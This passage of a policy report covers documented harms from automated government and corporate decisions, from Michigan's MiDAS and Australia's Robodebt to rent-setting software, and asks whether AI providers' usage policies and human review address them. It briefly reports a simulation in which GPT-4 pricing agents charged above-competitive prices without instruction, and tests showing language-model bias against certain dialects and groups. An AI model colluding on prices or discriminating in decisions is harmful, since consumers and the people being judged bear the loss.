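Around 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, a $52 million computer system, to find people who had claimed benefits while earning wages. Employers reported wages by the quarter, but people claimed benefits by the week, so the agency often spread a person's wages evenly over the quarter. Suppose a warehouse worker earned $6,500 by the end of February, lost her job and claimed benefits in March. Spread over the quarter's 13 weeks, her wages come to $500 a week, so she appears to have worked through March and hidden it.

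MiDAS then sent her a questionnaire. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" and described its rules. No reply within 10 days (14 by post) meant an automatic finding of deliberate fraud, and so did certain multiple-choice answers, even if she also said that she had not meant to mislead anyone. Many questionnaires went to online accounts that people no longer checked. The agency then demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took it from tax refunds and wages. It wanted $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380 from Patti Jo Cahoo, who learned the amount from her credit report.

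Michigan later reviewed every unappealed fraud finding from October 2013 to August 2015. The results appear in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Who made the fraud finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

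The better-known 93% error rate comes from the first 22,427 cases handled by computer alone (Associated Press, 2017). Neither figure is the share of people who owed nothing, because in most of the reversed cases the person had been overpaid but had not intended fraud. The harm in those cases was the accusation and the penalty. The 44% is also a poor estimate of how often staff would have erred without MiDAS, because the computer had picked the cases and staff applied the same rules.

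Some of the accused owed nothing. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency demanded $19,910 from Grant Bauserman and took his tax refund while his protest was still pending. Three months later it accepted that he had been entitled to all his benefits. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes people who lost homes and cars, went bankrupt and were still failing credit checks years later.

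### Due process claims

Cahoo and other plaintiffs argued that MiDAS violated both equal protection and *due process*, the constitutional requirement that a government follow a fair procedure before taking someone's property. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected the equal protection claim because the plaintiffs had not alleged intentional discrimination, but it let the due process claim proceed (Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019)).

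The Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it ends their payments. Since *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts have decided how much procedure is due by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake, how much extra safeguards would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. In *Mathews*, the Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing, partly because those benefits did not depend on financial need.

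A due process claim does not require statistics about race and can succeed even if the same error affects everyone, so it suits the family whose food assistance ended over a misread payslip. The mistake would probably have come to light if the agency had sent the family a letter stating the income it had recorded, $2,150, and given them time to reply before stopping the payments.

People can also bring such claims over a model that nobody outside the vendor can check. In Houston, public school teachers risked dismissal over scores that a private company calculated with a secret formula. A federal judge ruled in 2017 that their due process claim could go to trial because they had no way to verify the scores, and the school district settled.

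But due process concerns only procedure, so an agency that gives proper notice and a hearing can keep using a bad formula. It also binds only public bodies, and immunity often prevents people from recovering money. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), however, the Michigan Supreme Court held, four to three, that people can sue the state for damages over violations of the Michigan constitution if they have no other adequate remedy.

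The state settled three months later for $20 million. Bridge Michigan (2024) reported that a judge gave final approval in January 2024, nearly nine years after Bauserman's case began. About 3,200 people shared the money, an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. Most of the other people whose findings the state reversed received at most a refund, and refunds from the review totaled $20.8 million.

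Cahoo's case was less successful. The trial court refused to let it proceed as a class action, and in 2023 the agency's supervisors won because the four remaining plaintiffs could not show that the supervisors had violated any clearly established law (Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023)). The contractors that helped build MiDAS settled with four claimants for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*.

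### Home care in Arkansas

In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of help disabled people on Medicaid would get with tasks such as dressing and bathing. Nurses had previously assessed what each person needed. The algorithm sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment, and each person's group determined their hours. Recipients who sued said their hours had fallen by 43% on average (Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017)).

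About 100 people sought help from the plaintiffs' lawyers within a year, and senior officials testified that they did not understand the algorithm (Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*). The Verge reported in 2018 that the software had also mishandled cerebral palsy, affecting hundreds of people. The total harm is uncertain because some people's hours rose and the state had not published figures on who gained and who lost. The state had wanted an objective tool, and nurses can also make mistakes, but the cuts were so large that the tool was probably not just correcting nurses' mistakes.

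The plaintiffs won because the state had not given the public adequate notice of the rule that introduced the algorithm. In May 2018 a judge ordered the state to stop using it (Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *Judge: End care-hours setup* (2018)). He lifted the ban that October, after officials had held public hearings and adopted a new rule, so the state did not have to make the algorithm more accurate.

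The state changed methods anyway in January 2019. The new system found 30% of recipients ineligible for any care, and many lost it before they could appeal, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by advocates who fought both systems. Three disabled people brought a due process claim, which the state settled in 2023 for $460,000 and a promise to change its procedures (Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case over in-home care* (2023)).

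### Robodebt

Australia made an error much like Michigan's on a larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared the annual income employers reported to the tax office with the fortnightly income people declared when claiming benefits. If someone did not explain a discrepancy, the system usually spread the employer's figure evenly over the period it covered.

A student might earn A$13,000 between July and December, then claim benefits from January to June, when she has no work. Averaging her income over the year's 26 fortnights gives A$500 a fortnight. She seems to have earned A$500 in every fortnight for which she reported no income, so the government demands some of the benefits back. Australian law based entitlement on what people actually earned each fortnight, and the department's own lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging might not comply.

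Officials had previously investigated about 20,000 discrepancies a year, choosing the largest and asking employers for details where necessary. Under the new scheme, the government aimed to process 866,857 discrepancies from three years, or about 289,000 a year, with as little staff involvement as possible. These figures come from the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Like the hypothetical benefits agency at the start of this report, the government made each check much cheaper and then ran far more of them. It also left people to disprove debts up to five years old, although its website had told them to keep payslips for only six months.

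The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The judge wrote that many documented deaths were connected to the debts.

The victims filed a class action in November 2019, arguing that the government had been negligent and had kept money it had no right to. They did not allege discrimination. The government settled in 2021 for A$112 million, on top of refunds. The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of them new to the victims' lawyers. These supported a new claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that officials knew they were acting unlawfully or were recklessly indifferent to whether they were. The government agreed to pay another A$475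 million in compensation, and the court approved the deal in June 2026.

About 125,000 people have registered for a share, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). They can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or have their losses assessed individually. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, payments for assessed losses should start in mid-2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

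A related method affected even more people. For years, when a payslip covered parts of two benefit periods, the same department divided the pay evenly between them, which it has conceded was unlawful. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of robodebt* (2025) puts the resulting debts at A$4.31 billion, affecting almost three million people. But a court generally approved the department's method of recalculating the debts, and collection has resumed. The total overstates people's losses, because many may still owe about as much after the recalculation.

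Michigan's and Australia's averaging formulas were not learned from data, so Anthropic's exception for fixed rules could arguably cover a language model that applied the same formulas today.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the Dutch tax authority used a learning algorithm, its risk classification model, to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to contain errors. The applicant's nationality was one of the inputs. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores.

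A check alone did parents little harm. The ruin came from a legal rule that the authority applied to whatever the check found. A family that had failed to pay or document a small part of its own contribution could lose the whole year's benefit. If it had received €10,000 and could not prove a payment of €200, the authority could demand all €10,000 back. Officials also labelled many parents as fraudsters and refused them payment plans. Choosing whom to check at random would have spread this harm more evenly across nationalities but would not have reduced it.

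Parents who went to court mostly lost until the country's highest administrative court changed its reading of the law in 2019. A critical parliamentary report followed in December 2020, and the government resigned the next month. Parents recognised as victims receive at least €30,000, and €40,400 on average, according to the Dutch government's 2026 answers to parliament. The government had paid more than €1.7 billion by the end of 2025. It has also cancelled or taken over €887 million of parents' debts, according to NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024). The cabinet hopes to finish compensating parents for their financial losses by the end of 2027.

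The number of victims is harder to establish. More than 69,000 parents applied for compensation, and officials had recognised 37,700 as victims by October 2024 (Dutch Ministry of Finance's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2024)). But the newspaper NRC, citing seven sources and internal documents, has reported that at least 20,000 of the parents who received money were not victims (NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026)). Even if that is right, thousands of families were badly hurt.

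Discrimination played a larger part in the Dutch case than in Michigan or Australia. The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for using applicants' dual nationality in a way it called "unlawful, discriminatory and therefore improper" (IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*). But it imposed the fine under data protection law, and the parents' compensation came from a political decision.

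Amsterdam later tried to build a fairer model, called Smart Check, to pick out welfare applications for further investigation. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw examined it in 2025. In early tests, the model wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch citizens. Engineers adjusted the training data, and the gap nearly disappeared. But when the city tried the model on about 1,600 real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often instead, and did not outperform caseworkers. Few people were harmed, because the city tested the model first, measured its mistakes and then abandoned it.

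### Tax audits

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn et al., 2023) found that the IRS, the US tax agency, audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of everyone else. Most of the gap arose among people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit, which supports low-paid workers. The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses.

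The cause was partly the choice of target, as with the hospital algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness. An agency can look for returns that are likely to contain some error or for those with the most unpaid tax. In the researchers' simulations, the first approach selected more Black taxpayers, but the second did not. The IRS could therefore have found more unpaid tax with a smaller racial gap.

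An audit can delay a refund for months, and people who do not answer the letters can lose the credit. But the study measured who was audited, not how many people wrongly lost money. The IRS accepted the main finding in 2023 and said it would cut back on audits of this credit. Affected taxpayers received no compensation, and a constitutional claim would have required proof that the IRS intended to discriminate.

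### Exam grades and AI-writing detectors

When Britain cancelled school exams in 2020, teachers in England predicted each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in every subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, then used a formula to set the final grades. For larger classes, the formula based the grades on the school's results in earlier years, adjusted for the current pupils' previous exam results, and assigned them in rank order. A brilliant pupil at a school where nobody had recently earned a top grade could easily miss one. Classes of five or fewer kept their teachers' grades, which helped private schools because they had more small classes.

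The formula lowered 39% of teachers' A-level grades. Not all of these changes were mistakes, since teachers had been generous. Their predictions would have given an A or A* to about 38% of entries, compared with 25% the year before. But pupils had not sat exams that could show who deserved the higher grade, and some lost university places over the results. After four days of protests, and with legal challenges in preparation, the government gave every pupil the higher of the teacher's grade and the formula's. It probably acted so quickly in large part because so many families were affected at once.

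Students face accusations of cheating with AI one at a time. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023), Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for an English proficiency test. The detectors classified an average of 61% of these essays as AI-generated, but made few mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. They looked for predictable wording, which is common in second-language writing.

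Newer detectors make fewer mistakes, but a detector that wrongly flags 1% of honest essays would still flag 1,000 a year at a university that checks 100,000 of them. Australia's ABC reported in 2025 that the Australian Catholic University had recorded nearly 6,000 misconduct cases in the previous year, about 90% of them related to AI. The university dismissed about a quarter of all referrals and has since stopped using its detector. Some students waited months for a decision, with their results withheld while they applied for jobs. Lecturers without a detector would also accuse some innocent students, but probably fewer, because they would not have software flagging thousands of essays.

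In the Netherlands, the agency that pays student grants used a simple risk profile to choose whom to investigate for lying about living away from home. The profile assigned higher risk scores to younger students, vocational students and those living near their parents, which led to more checks on students from migrant families. In November 2024 the government decided to refund more than 10,000 students (NL Times' *Benefits scandal*).

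### Wrongful arrests after facial recognition

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. An analyst had searched a database for a face from blurry security footage, and the software had returned Williams's old driving licence photo as its ninth-best match. The police put the photo in a line-up and showed the line-up to a security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft. She picked Williams, who spent about 30 hours in custody after his arrest.

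Williams sued, arguing mainly that the police lacked good grounds to arrest him. Detroit settled in 2024 for $300,000 and agreed not to arrest anyone based on a facial recognition match alone, or on a match followed only by a line-up.

By January 2025, The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed facial recognition matches, and more have come to light since. The true number is unknown, because police seldom disclose that they used the software, and a suspect who pleads guilty may never find out. Most of the known victims are Black. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST found that many algorithms produced false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Black and Asian faces as for white ones, although the gaps were much smaller for the best algorithms. Witnesses misidentify people too, and better software might prevent some wrongful arrests.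 But a search of millions of photos is especially likely to find an innocent person who looks like the culprit, so a witness who then picks that person from a line-up adds little evidence.

### The COMPAS dispute

Many US courts use software to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 ProPublica examined one such tool, COMPAS, using the records of about 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that ProPublica had measured fairness the wrong way, but both sides' figures were correct.

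| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Of those who did not reoffend, share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share rated lower risk | 28% | 48% |
| Of those rated higher risk, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised the first two rows, which show that the tool's errors fell more heavily on Black defendants. Northpointe emphasised the third, which shows that defendants rated high risk reoffended at about the same rate in both groups. A score is *calibrated* if people with the same score reoffend at the same rate, whatever their group.

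When two groups reoffend at different rates, a calibrated score generally cannot also give them equal error rates. A tool with only two scores is perfectly calibrated if, in both groups, 60% of people with a high score reoffend and 20% of those with a low score do.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 500 (300 reoffend) | 250 (150 reoffend) |
| Low score | 500 (100 reoffend) | 750 (150 reoffend) |
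| Overall reoffending rate | 40% | 30% |
| Of those who do not reoffend, share with a high score | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Of those who reoffend, share with a low score | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

Let *h* be the share of a group with high scores. The group's overall reoffending rate is then 0.2 + 0.4*h*, so a group that reoffends more must have a larger *h*. Among the people who do not reoffend, the share with a high score is:

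0.4*h* ÷ (0.8 − 0.4*h*) = *h* ÷ (2 − *h*)

This rate also rises with *h*, so it cannot be the same for both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a general version in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). The only exceptions are groups with equal reoffending rates and tools that predict perfectly.

A court could equalise the errors by requiring a higher score before it treats someone in Group A as dangerous. But it would then treat two people with the same risk differently because of their group, which is disparate treatment if the groups are races. If the court uses the same threshold for both groups, more people in Group A will be wrongly treated as dangerous because their group's average is higher. There is no mathematical way to decide which of these outcomes is worse.

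The dispute also depends on how researchers measure reoffending. ProPublica's data recorded new arrests and charges, not crimes. If police are more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, the true difference in reoffending is smaller than the recorded one, and a score that looks calibrated overstates the risk for Black defendants.

These figures also don't show that COMPAS made defendants worse off, since judges without it also have to guess. Dressel and Farid, in *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018), found that COMPAS was right about 65% of the time, roughly as often as untrained people recruited online. A formula using only age and the number of previous convictions did equally well. In a simulation with New York City data, Kleinberg and co-authors estimated that an algorithm could have reduced the number of people jailed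 before trial by up to 42% without increasing crime, if judges had followed it.

Defendants have had little success challenging risk scores in court. Eric Loomis argued that Wisconsin had violated his right to due process by using COMPAS at his sentencing, because the company that makes it kept its method secret. The state's Supreme Court ruled against him in 2016, allowing judges to consider the score if it does not determine the sentence and comes with written warnings about its limits.

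### Harm scores by domain

The score in brackets again covers only language models. There is little evidence about their decisions in these areas except from tests. Researchers at the testing company ETS found in 2024 that GPT-4o scored essays by Asian American students further below human graders' scores than it did other students' essays. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), writing in *Nature*, gave models statements from hypothetical defendants and found that the models recommended conviction and death sentences more often when the defendant spoke African American English. Newer models may do better on both tests.

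| Domain | Harm | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefits | 3 (0) | Averaging formulas and automatic fraud findings took money from hundreds of thousands of people; no good evidence on language models |
| Education | 2 (1) | A formula cost pupils grades and university places for several days, and detectors have led to false accusations; a language model marked some groups' essays down in a test |
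| Policing | 2 (0) | Police have jailed innocent people after false facial recognition matches, but the known cases are few |
| Criminal courts | 1 (1) | COMPAS made more errors against Black defendants, but nobody has shown that they fared worse than under judges alone; language models showed dialect bias in tests |

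## Harmful automated decisions that the policies do not list

Under Anthropic's policy, a supermarket that uses Claude to set a cashier's pay must have a qualified person review the figure, but it may use Claude to set a different price for each customer without review. Providers' lists of sensitive areas also omit setting rents, closing bank accounts and choosing who sees a job advert. Some of these decisions have cost people money on a large scale, and rent-setting has led to settlements worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

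### Where the wording stops

Anthropic's closed list often omits these decisions while covering similar ones. It covers insurance premiums and loan interest rates but no other consumer prices. Its housing area covers rental applications and evictions but not rents. A bank acting on Claude's advice needs a qualified reviewer before it closes a customer's credit line, but not before it closes her current account. Anthropic's ban on surveillance also exempts fraud screening that customers have agreed to.

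OpenAI's open list can also cover decisions it does not name, but only if they materially affect someone. That would include freezing an account that holds this month's rent, but not adding 80 cents to the price of a box of eggs. Google's list is open too, but a customer would have to show that the higher price affected their "individual rights", and nobody has a right to a particular price.

| Decision | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
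|---|---|---|---|
| One shopper's price | Not listed | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Rent | Not listed | Arguable for a large increase | Doubtful |
| Freezing or closing a bank account | Not listed, except loans and credit lines | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| Closing a platform account | Not listed, unless it suspends or dismisses a worker | Arguable | Arguable |
| Who sees a job or housing advert | Not listed | Arguable | Arguable |

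Broader bans may cover the worst cases. Anthropic prohibits practices that exploit a person's social or economic situation, and OpenAI prohibits exploiting people's vulnerabilities. Either ban could stop a taxi company from charging more because a passenger is having a medical emergency. Anthropic also forbids customers to break the law, which rules out price-fixing and illegal discrimination.

### Prices for one shopper

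Federal Trade Commission staff (FTC, 2025) published initial findings from six companies that help shops set prices using personal data. The staff reported that the companies had at least 250 clients, including grocery chains, and could use a shopper's location, purchases and mouse movements. Several companies claimed that their tools raised clients' revenue by 2–5%. The staff gave only hypothetical examples of shops using the tools, and did not establish how the tools affected prices.

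A test of the delivery company Instacart provides better evidence that shoppers see different prices. In September 2025, 437 volunteers put the same groceries in their online baskets at the same time. Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) analyses the 193 usable results. About 74% of the items had more than one price, and basket totals varied by about 7%. At one Safeway in Washington, the price of a dozen eggs ranged from $3.99 to $4.79.

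The report converts this into a "cost swing" of about $1,200 a year for a family of four, which is the difference between always getting the highest prices and always getting the lowest. If Instacart assigned prices at random, most families would end up near the average. The researchers found no significant link between prices and shoppers' age, race, gender or income, so the test is weak evidence that Instacart charged people according to what they would pay. It also can't show what everyone would have paid under a single price. Instacart ended the programme in December 2025, after the report attracted criticism, according to Fortune (2025).

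Charging people different prices is usually lawful in the United States. Federal law forbids a shop to charge a customer more because of race, but the customer has to prove that the shop intended to discriminate. Princeton Review set prices for its online tutoring by postcode. ProPublica found in 2015 that this made Asian customers almost twice as likely as others to be offered a higher price, but that gap alone would not support a federal claim because it does not prove intent.

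In its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (2026), the FTC acknowledges that it cannot ban personalized pricing outright. It proposes to treat a hidden personal price as probably unfair or deceptive where shoppers expect everyone to pay the same. One example is a grocery chain that charges more for milk because several children live in the customer's home. The chain could still charge the higher price if it clearly disclosed the reason and the data it used.

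New York and New Jersey have passed laws aimed at personalised pricing, as WilmerHale's *FTC Issues Proposed Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) notes. New York's law requires a notice beside the price. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on Personalized Pricing* (2026) describes a growing number of class actions, so legal exposure may be rising.

### Rent-setting software

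RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. Two landlords with empty flats in similar buildings would normally each cut rent to attract tenants before the other does. Software that draws on both landlords' private data can recommend that neither cuts. If both follow the recommendation, tenants pay more, even though the landlords never speak to each other.

The Justice Department (2025) said RealPage held a "massive reservoir" of sensitive data from competing landlords. According to ProPublica, prosecutors said one landlord began raising rents within a week of adopting RealPage's software and had raised them by more than 25% within 11 months. RealPage's lawyer said the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies.

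One landlord's increases are weak evidence, because rents were rising in many cities anyway. The White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated in 2024 that tenants in buildings using pricing software paid an average of $70 a month extra, or $3.8 billion in total in 2023. The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim put the increase at about $25 a month. They found that landlords using the software cut rents faster in a downturn, which partly supports RealPage's defence. Both estimates depend on a model of what rents would have been under competition.

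Tenants sued under antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree on prices, with or without software. RealPage and dozens of landlords settled for a total of $359,925,000, according to the official website for claimants, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing. *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026) reports that a federal court has approved the deal. The fund covers seven years of rent but is less than a tenth of the White House estimate for 2023 alone. In a separate case, the District of Columbia obtained $9.3 million from two landlords (Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*).

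RealPage's proposed settlement with the federal government included no penalty. Baker McKenzie (2025) explains that RealPage would have to train its models on data at least 12 months old and could not report rents to landlords for any area smaller than a state. New York went further in 2025 and banned software that coordinates rents between landlords. A landlord whose rent-setting model uses only its own records and public adverts faces much less legal risk.

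If Anthropic had chosen its areas by customers' legal exposure, rent-setting would have been an obvious one to include. A general ban on illegal uses covers price-fixing, but it also covers illegal discrimination in hiring, which Anthropic lists separately.

### Frozen and closed accounts

The best evidence on bank accounts comes from a 2022 settlement between the CFPB and Wells Fargo. The bureau found that the bank had frozen more than a million accounts because a faulty automated filter flagged deposits as possibly fraudulent. Customers could not reach any of their money at the bank for an average of at least two weeks. Wells Fargo agreed to pay these customers $160 million, an average of at most about $160 per account.

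Also in 2022, regulators fined Bank of America $225 million, partly over a crude fraud filter that froze prepaid cards holding people's unemployment benefits. For someone with no wages or savings, a frozen card could mean missing rent or going without food.

Banks have to stop fraud, and some of the frozen accounts may have been fraudulent. The harm comes from freezing honest customers' money for longer than necessary. British banks closed about 343,000 accounts in 2021–22, up from 45,000 five years earlier, according to regulatory data published in 2023. Nobody has shown how many of those closures were mistakes or how many were prompted by software.

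An American bank can generally close an account for almost any reason its contract allows. Federal law forbids it to tell a customer that it has reported her to the authorities as suspicious, so she may never learn why it closed her account. If the bank relied on a consumer report, it usually has to send her an adverse action notice. The CFPB's cases show that a badly designed filter can still be unlawful, but a customer who brings her own claim often has to take it to arbitration.

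Online platforms can also cut people off from things they need. In 2021, Google's software flagged photos that a father in San Francisco had taken of his young son for a doctor. He lost his email, phone service and years of family photos. The New York Times reported in 2022 that the police had cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account.

US courts usually dismiss suits over closed platform accounts because of the platforms' terms and federal protections for their moderation decisions. The European Union's Digital Services Act gives users more rights, generally requiring platforms to explain why they closed an account and let the user appeal. In 2023 an Amsterdam court ruled against Uber over drivers it had removed for alleged fraud, finding that the company's human checks were largely symbolic.

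### Who sees a job or housing advert

A person can miss a job without anyone rejecting her if the advertising system never shows her the vacancy. For *Discrimination through optimization* (2019), Ali and co-authors bought Facebook adverts for different jobs, with the same budget and target audience. Adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, while adverts for supermarket cashiers reached one that was 85% female. About 75% of the people who saw adverts for taxi jobs were Black.

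The researchers had not asked for any of these differences. Facebook's system predicted who would respond to each advert and showed it to them. To check whether users' reactions caused the skew, the team ran adverts with nearly transparent images that looked blank to people but were still readable by software. The skew remained, so Facebook's automated reading of the images must have caused at least part of it.

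Men and women might also differ in their qualifications for a job, so Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) compared adverts for similar jobs with the same requirements, such as delivering for Domino's and for Instacart. Facebook still showed the Instacart advert to relatively more women. They found no such skew on LinkedIn. Neither study measured how many people missed out on a job, and many could have found the vacancies elsewhere.

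The Fair Housing Act and Title VII both cover discriminatory advertising. In 2022 the Justice Department settled a housing case against Facebook's owner, Meta. Meta paid $115,054, the maximum penalty under the housing law, and agreed to compare the people who saw each housing advert with the people eligible to see it, and to adjust delivery when the two groups differed. By the end of 2023, the difference between the groups had to be no more than 10% by sex for 91.7% of these adverts, and no more than 10% by estimated race for 81%. Meta said it would extend the system to job and credit adverts. The agreement was due to expire in June 2026, so Meta may no longer have to meet these targets.

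### Small losses that nobody can see

Shoppers, tenants and jobseekers see only how a company treated them, so they cannot tell when others got a better deal. Finding the price differences at Instacart took hundreds of volunteers shopping at the same moment. A shopper who discovered she had paid 80 cents more would have no reason to hire a lawyer, although the company would gain a great deal by charging millions of people the extra 80 cents. A customer whose bank closes her account, by contrast, notices at once and can suffer a severe loss, but she may still not know the reason or whether the bank treats other people the same way.

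Small losses are hard to weigh against large ones. For example, a company might overcharge five million households by $60 a year, while a government agency might wrongly take $20,000 from each of 5,000 people.

| | Overcharge | Wrongful debts |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | 5,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Annual income of each | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| Loss for each | $60 | $20,000 |
| Total loss | $300 million | $100 million |

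The overcharge is three times as large in dollars as the wrongful debts. But a dollar usually matters more to somebody who has less. If its value doubles whenever a person's income halves, the wrongful debts do about 10% more total harm than the overcharge. If its value quadruples, they do about four times as much. Economists use both assumptions, and the data on prices and debts cannot show which is right.

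Measuring harm in money also leaves out some of the damage. The company can later refund $60 with interest, but the agency cannot undo an eviction. Still, small overcharges add up if many companies make them, and they burden poor households most. The poorest fifth of American households spent 33% of their pretax income on food in 2024, compared with 12.2% for middle-income households, according to *FTC moves to make retailers disclose use of ‘personalized pricing’* (Hong, 2026). A 5% overcharge on food would therefore take about 1.7% of a poor household's pretax income and 0.6% of a middle-income household's.

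### The case for leaving these decisions out

Personalised prices can help people who could not afford the standard price. Dube and Misra (2017), in *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, found that more than 60% of customers would pay less under personalised pricing. But the customers they studied were businesses buying a recruitment service, so the result may not apply to people buying food.

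A newer study by Durrmeyer, Fournel and Samano used the purchases of 20,748 loyalty-card holders at an American supermarket. Nordqvist (2026) reports in *Personalized grocery prices could help most shoppers while costing others more* that 84.1% of shoppers would gain from personal prices, but shoppers as a whole would lose and the supermarket's profit would rise by 7.1%. For example, if 84 shoppers each save $1 and 16 each pay $8 more, the group loses $44. The simulation ignored competition from other supermarkets, which might limit the price increases.

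The shoppers who gain from personal pricing are not necessarily poor. A shop gives its best prices to people who would otherwise shop elsewhere, which a poor parent without a car may be unable to do. Personal pricing could therefore help some poor families and hurt others, and a provider would struggle to tell from a single request which it would do.

The practical objection to human review is stronger. Instacart handled nearly 300 million orders in 2024. If each had 20 items and a reviewer spent 10 seconds on each price, the work would take more than 8,000 full-time staff. They would also find little, because a reviewer who sees eggs at $4.79 cannot tell that another shopper is paying $3.99. Disclosing the practice or regularly comparing prices between groups would work better, much as Meta agreed to compare audiences instead of checking each advert.

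This objection does not explain Anthropic's list very well. Anthropic requires review when a model prices an insurance policy, unless the model only applies a fixed formula, even though insurers quote prices to huge numbers of people. The objection fails for bank accounts, because reviewing all 343,000 British closures at 15 minutes each would take about 43 full-time staff.

A better reason for leaving these decisions out may be that general models rarely make them yet. RealPage, Instacart and Meta used specialised systems that no general provider's usage policy governs. General models could make more of these decisions as shops and landlords adopt AI agents. In simulations by Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), competing sellers that used GPT-4 to set prices charged more than they would have in a competitive market, although nobody had told the models to cooperate.

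### Provisional scores

As before, exposure is for a US deployer, and the harm score in brackets covers language models alone.

| Decision | Exposure | Harm | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shopper's price | 1 | 1 (0) | Some states regulate the practice, mainly through disclosure; tests show different prices but not who loses overall |
| Rent | 3 | 2 (1) | Landlords have paid large antitrust settlements; estimates suggest that millions of tenants paid more |
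| Bank account | 2 | 2 (0) | Regulators have punished faulty filters, but individual claims face serious barriers; many customers lost access to their money for weeks, though nobody has counted the severe losses |
| Platform account | 0 | 2 (0) | US courts usually dismiss these suits; some people have lost important accounts by mistake |
| Job or housing advert | 2 | 1 (0) | Civil rights law applies, but people rarely know what they were not shown; tests found skewed audiences but did not measure lost jobs or homes |

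## Whether human review prevents the harm

Almost every restriction in the usage policies relies on human review. Spatola (2026) observes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that American policymakers are also making it the default safeguard in their rules for government AI. In experiments, reviewers often follow biased advice, and many who overrule an algorithm make its results worse. Social workers who screen reports of child abuse have done much better, but under conditions that usage policies rarely require.

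### Green's objection

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people generally can't notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes as these policies require. The policies also make faulty tools look acceptable, because an agency can point to the official who approves each result and then face fewer questions about whether it should use the tool at all.

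Green also applies the argument to companies, warning in an op-ed quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (2021) against treating even "meaningful" human involvement as an antidote to harm. Anthropic uses almost the same word when it tells reviewers to "meaningfully" review recommendations.

The bulk refusals at Cigna fit Green's account well, because a doctor signed each one. But they show only that some reviewers don't look at what they sign, which leaves open whether people can catch a model's mistakes when they do look.

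### People reviewing biased hiring advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people recruited online to screen candidates for 16 occupations, from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two white candidates and two Black, Hispanic or Asian candidates were about equally qualified, while the fifth candidate's experience was for a different job. In most rounds, participants also saw recommendations that the researchers had designed to imitate an AI system, with or without a racial preference.

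The results for well-paid jobs were:

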